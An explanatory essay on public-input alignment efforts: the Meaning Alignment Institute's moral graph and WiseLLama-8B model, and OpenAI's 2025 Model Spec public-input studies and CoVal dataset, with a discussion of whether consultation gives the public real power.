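An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute, apparently from early 2024, describes the work as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for fine-tuning an open model. The list marks the project as funded and in progress but doesn't name the funder. In a brief final report on Manifund, Klingefjord wrote that the funding had come from other sources and referred readers to the institute's newsletter.

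Generating the data was a sensible engineering decision because a language model can produce values for thousands of situations for far less than interviews cost, and the team could find out whether a model learns anything useful from values cards before paying participants to write more. But it removed the democratic part of Democratic Fine-Tuning. Edelman and Klingefjord had counted on people being able to see how they had contributed, or could contribute, to the model's values, and nobody contributes to a synthetic graph in that sense.

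### WiseLLama-8B

The model came out in 2024. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the page that documents it, the institute started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model made by Meta, and trained it on synthetic conversations. It prepared the data in three steps:

1. It gathered and generated questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory.
2. A language model reasoned about each user's situation and listed the things worth attending to in it.
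3. The language model wrote an answer that took those considerations into account.

The institute then trained Llama to imitate such answers and refined it with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

WiseLLama also labels parts of its answers with the situation and the consideration behind them. In the institute's example, the situation is "forbidden thrills", the consideration is the feeling of being fully alive and present, and the labeled sentence is about the rush of extreme sports. The institute had planned something similar in 2023, when it wanted models to output their values so users could inspect them.

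The label comes before the sentence, so it can influence it. But a model can also learn to produce a fitting label and a fitting sentence without the label affecting the sentence much. Someone could test this by swapping in a different consideration and seeing whether the sentence changes to match.

#### Did it use the participants' graph?

Almost certainly, no model was trained on the moral graph in any substantial way. The institute's description of WiseLLama's training doesn't mention the trial, its participants or any judgments about which values are wiser. It also lists the model's reliance on synthetic data as a limitation. WiseLLama therefore learned from considerations like those on a values card, but the documented procedure doesn't use the arrows that distinguish a moral graph from a set of cards. The institute released the datasets and the code that generated them, so anyone could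 search them for material from the trial's 85 cards, for example in the instructions to the language model.

Leaving people out also creates a problem under the team's definition of a value, because whether a criterion is constitutive depends on the person. The institute tried to keep only constitutive considerations in the synthetic data, but it had no participants to say which considerations were constitutive for them. At best, it could select those that someone might plausibly cherish.

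The institute recruited 78 crowd workers to judge answers to questions that the model had not seen in training. They found the model's answers more interesting and novel, and the institute reported that the model lectured users less. The institute did not consider the results conclusive. Even a much larger study of this kind would test WiseLLama and provide little evidence about whether 500 Americans had produced a good guide for a chatbot.

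A proper test of the graph would train three copies of the same model. One would learn from the participants' graph, another from values that a language model generated for the same questions, and a third from the participants' cards with the arrows reversed. If people couldn't tell the first copy from the second, the public's input would have made little difference to the model's behavior. If they liked the third as much as the first, the judgments about wisdom would have added little to the cards. The experiment could use a model as small as WiseLLama.

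WiseLLama has been little used. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has shown as few as four downloads in a month.

#### Where the institute went next

By 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute had turned to larger questions about markets and institutions. Its newsletter archive lists a June 2025 proposal for "market intermediaries", an economic mechanism meant to serve human flourishing after very capable AI arrives, and an August call for people to test a social app for research on the idea. In July, Klingefjord, Edelman and Lowe announced Full-Stack Alignment, a program to align AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. Klingefjord returned to the character of AI models in February 2026 with a post on Claude's new constitution. The institute's Hugging Face profile still describes Moral Graph Elicitation as a way to "crowdsource moral wisdom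 and fine-tune models accordingly". This accurately describes the method's purpose, but readers could mistake it for a claim that the institute has done both.

### OpenAI's later work on public input

Since OpenAI made its promises in January 2024, most of what it has published on public input has been about the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version in May 2024 and described it as complementing the company's collective alignment work.

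OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI said that early insights had "directly informed some modifications", though the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It did not identify the modifications, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were important.

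The revised Spec also has different priorities from DFT. Its chain of command ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users', and it gives developers and users a lot of control within OpenAI's limits. DFT's designers worried most about models that do whatever their operators want. A moral graph could still have helped OpenAI choose how a model behaves when nobody has given it instructions, but it couldn't have overridden a developer's instructions unless OpenAI changed the ranking.

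#### How people were asked in 2025

OpenAI gave a much more detailed account in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer, and could add their own. They did not have to read the Model Spec.

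To find out where participants disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that some of this agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preference data rather than from the Spec. The biggest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

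OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points the automated method missed, such as the weight participants would give to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but having a researcher read every response would not work with many more participants.

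Staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt. OpenAI warned that proposals were less likely to succeed the higher they reached in the Spec's hierarchy, especially if they affected the rules that developers and users can't override. It also said it had not shown participants the final proposals. DFT's team, by contrast, asked participants whether their own value was in a fair position in the finished graph.

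#### What changed as a result

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article on an AI news site, reports that OpenAI adopted a change clarifying that its models may produce political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI refused because this could enable individual targeting on a large scale. OpenAI postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, saying that it needed more research and product work.

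The refusal on political content is easy to defend. Someone ranking four answers to one request sees a single user getting help, but the danger comes from millions of such messages at once. OpenAI also noted that the study had measured individual preferences without asking people to consider wider social effects. If the process had included real discussion, participants might have raised the problem before the company had to.

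The adopted change was modest. OpenAI distinguished clarifying a principle from changing one, and LLMBase describes the political change as a clarification. Adding a sentence to the Spec also may not change a model's behavior, because models follow the Spec imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledged that a full check would require asking people about both the proposed change and its effects on the model.

#### A dataset of reasons

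OpenAI returned to the same participants' answers in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria that people had rated and written for 986 prompts, so that others could study why people prefer one answer to another. One version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including contradictory ones, and a shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

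This is the closest OpenAI's published work comes to DFT's goal of learning people's reasons as well as their choices. Under the short list for a prompt about universal basic income, for example, an answer should cite evidence from real pilots, give arguments on both sides, discuss the effect on people's incentive to work, and avoid suggesting that poorer people are lazy. Like the criteria on a values card, these requirements are specific enough to check an answer against.

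The two methods combine people's input very differently. In the full version of CoVal, a criterion's weight is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 has a weight of 12, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10, and nobody else rates, has a weight of 10.

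A lone participant can thus have considerable influence on the score but cannot persuade anyone, because participants did not see the criteria that others wrote. DFT's central hope was that people would recognize a wiser value when they read someone else's, which CoVal participants could not do. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal's short version also favors the dominant views among participants, because it favors the criteria with the highest average ratings.

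CoVal includes a test that DFT lacks. The researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts, then checked whether the criteria predicted their choices. Given two answers, people preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about three out of four comparisons. So people's stated reasons help predict which answers they will like, but they don't reliably predict one person's choice.

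Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to score existing OpenAI models and suggested it could support controlled training experiments. They did not report training a model on it.

### Did OpenAI use DFT without saying so?

There is good evidence that the moral graph had no direct role in the August 2025 study or CoVal. OpenAI described both methods from recruitment to results, and neither involved values cards, stories about becoming wiser or arrows between values. OpenAI did not credit DFT in either account.

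There is no evidence that OpenAI trained a model on the graph in the rest of its work, but that doesn't rule it out. The company doesn't publish everything that goes into its models, and it could have tried the graph in an experiment that failed or that it never wrote up. Teddy Lee said in April 2024 that his team was incorporating a number of the grant prototypes, but he didn't say which ones, so the graph could have been among them.

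DFT may also have influenced how people at OpenAI thought. Tyna Eloundou, who helped organize the grants and commented on the team's 2024 paper, worked on both the 2025 study and CoVal. She knew about a project that asked people for the reasons behind their opinions before she co-wrote another that did the same. But anyone dissatisfied with rankings alone might have the same idea, and nothing in either publication traces it to DFT. OpenAI could settle the matter by naming the prototypes it tried and saying what happened to them.

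### Does public input give the public any power?

OpenAI's own call for applications had warned of "participation washing". The criticism is that a company can gain a reputation for being democratic, without giving anything up, by asking the public for advice it need not follow. LLMBase makes a mild version of this criticism of the 2025 study, noting that the provider, not the people it surveyed, keeps final authority.

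Lee made a sharper argument in his talk, although he was defending the work. He distinguished between giving people access to AI, letting them build with it, sharing the profits, and sharing the power to decide. He considered the last the most important because whoever holds that power can take away the rest. People can't count on a free version of a chatbot, for example, if the company alone decides how long to offer it. The same reasoning applies to public input. OpenAI decides when to ask for it, which prompts people see and which proposals to adopt, and it could stop asking.

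In the same talk, published by OpenAI, Lee gave several reasons why the company would want to share decisions. One was that no small group can be trusted to always choose well for everyone else. He also said that public input could make models more attractive in local markets, and that legislators are less likely to take "more severe action" if models behave as people want. A company can gain these benefits from consulting people even if it keeps every decision to itself, which is why a critic would worry about consultation taking the place of law. The consultation can still be sincere, since a company can want both good rules and satisfied customers.

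OpenAI says no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behavior is shaped. "Control" is too strong a word for what happened in 2025. Participants ranked answers, then models and researchers turned the rankings into proposals, and OpenAI's staff chose among the proposals. OpenAI's account of the study was more modest, and listed legitimacy as a limitation because people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated parts.

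In the 2025 study, OpenAI changed some wording, published the data and explained why it rejected popular proposals, which allows outsiders to argue with it. That doesn't fit well with the cynical view that OpenAI consults only for show. The criticism about power is still right, because participants had no way to make OpenAI follow their advice or to appeal when it didn't.

The criticism applies more strongly to DFT. Its participants, in both parties, thought their contributions would probably help shape a wise version of ChatGPT, but there is no public record of such a version. Under the grant terms, the results would not bind OpenAI. Those terms were for the teams, though, and a participant who was "happy to help improve ChatGPT" may have expected more.

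OpenAI could share some power without promising to obey every survey. It could reasonably start with the Spec's defaults, which developers and users can already change. OpenAI could commit in advance to adopting any change to a default if two thirds of participants approve the final wording, unless an independent panel finds a serious safety problem and publishes its reasons. This would give the public the final say on at least some questions and let the company keep its strictest rules.
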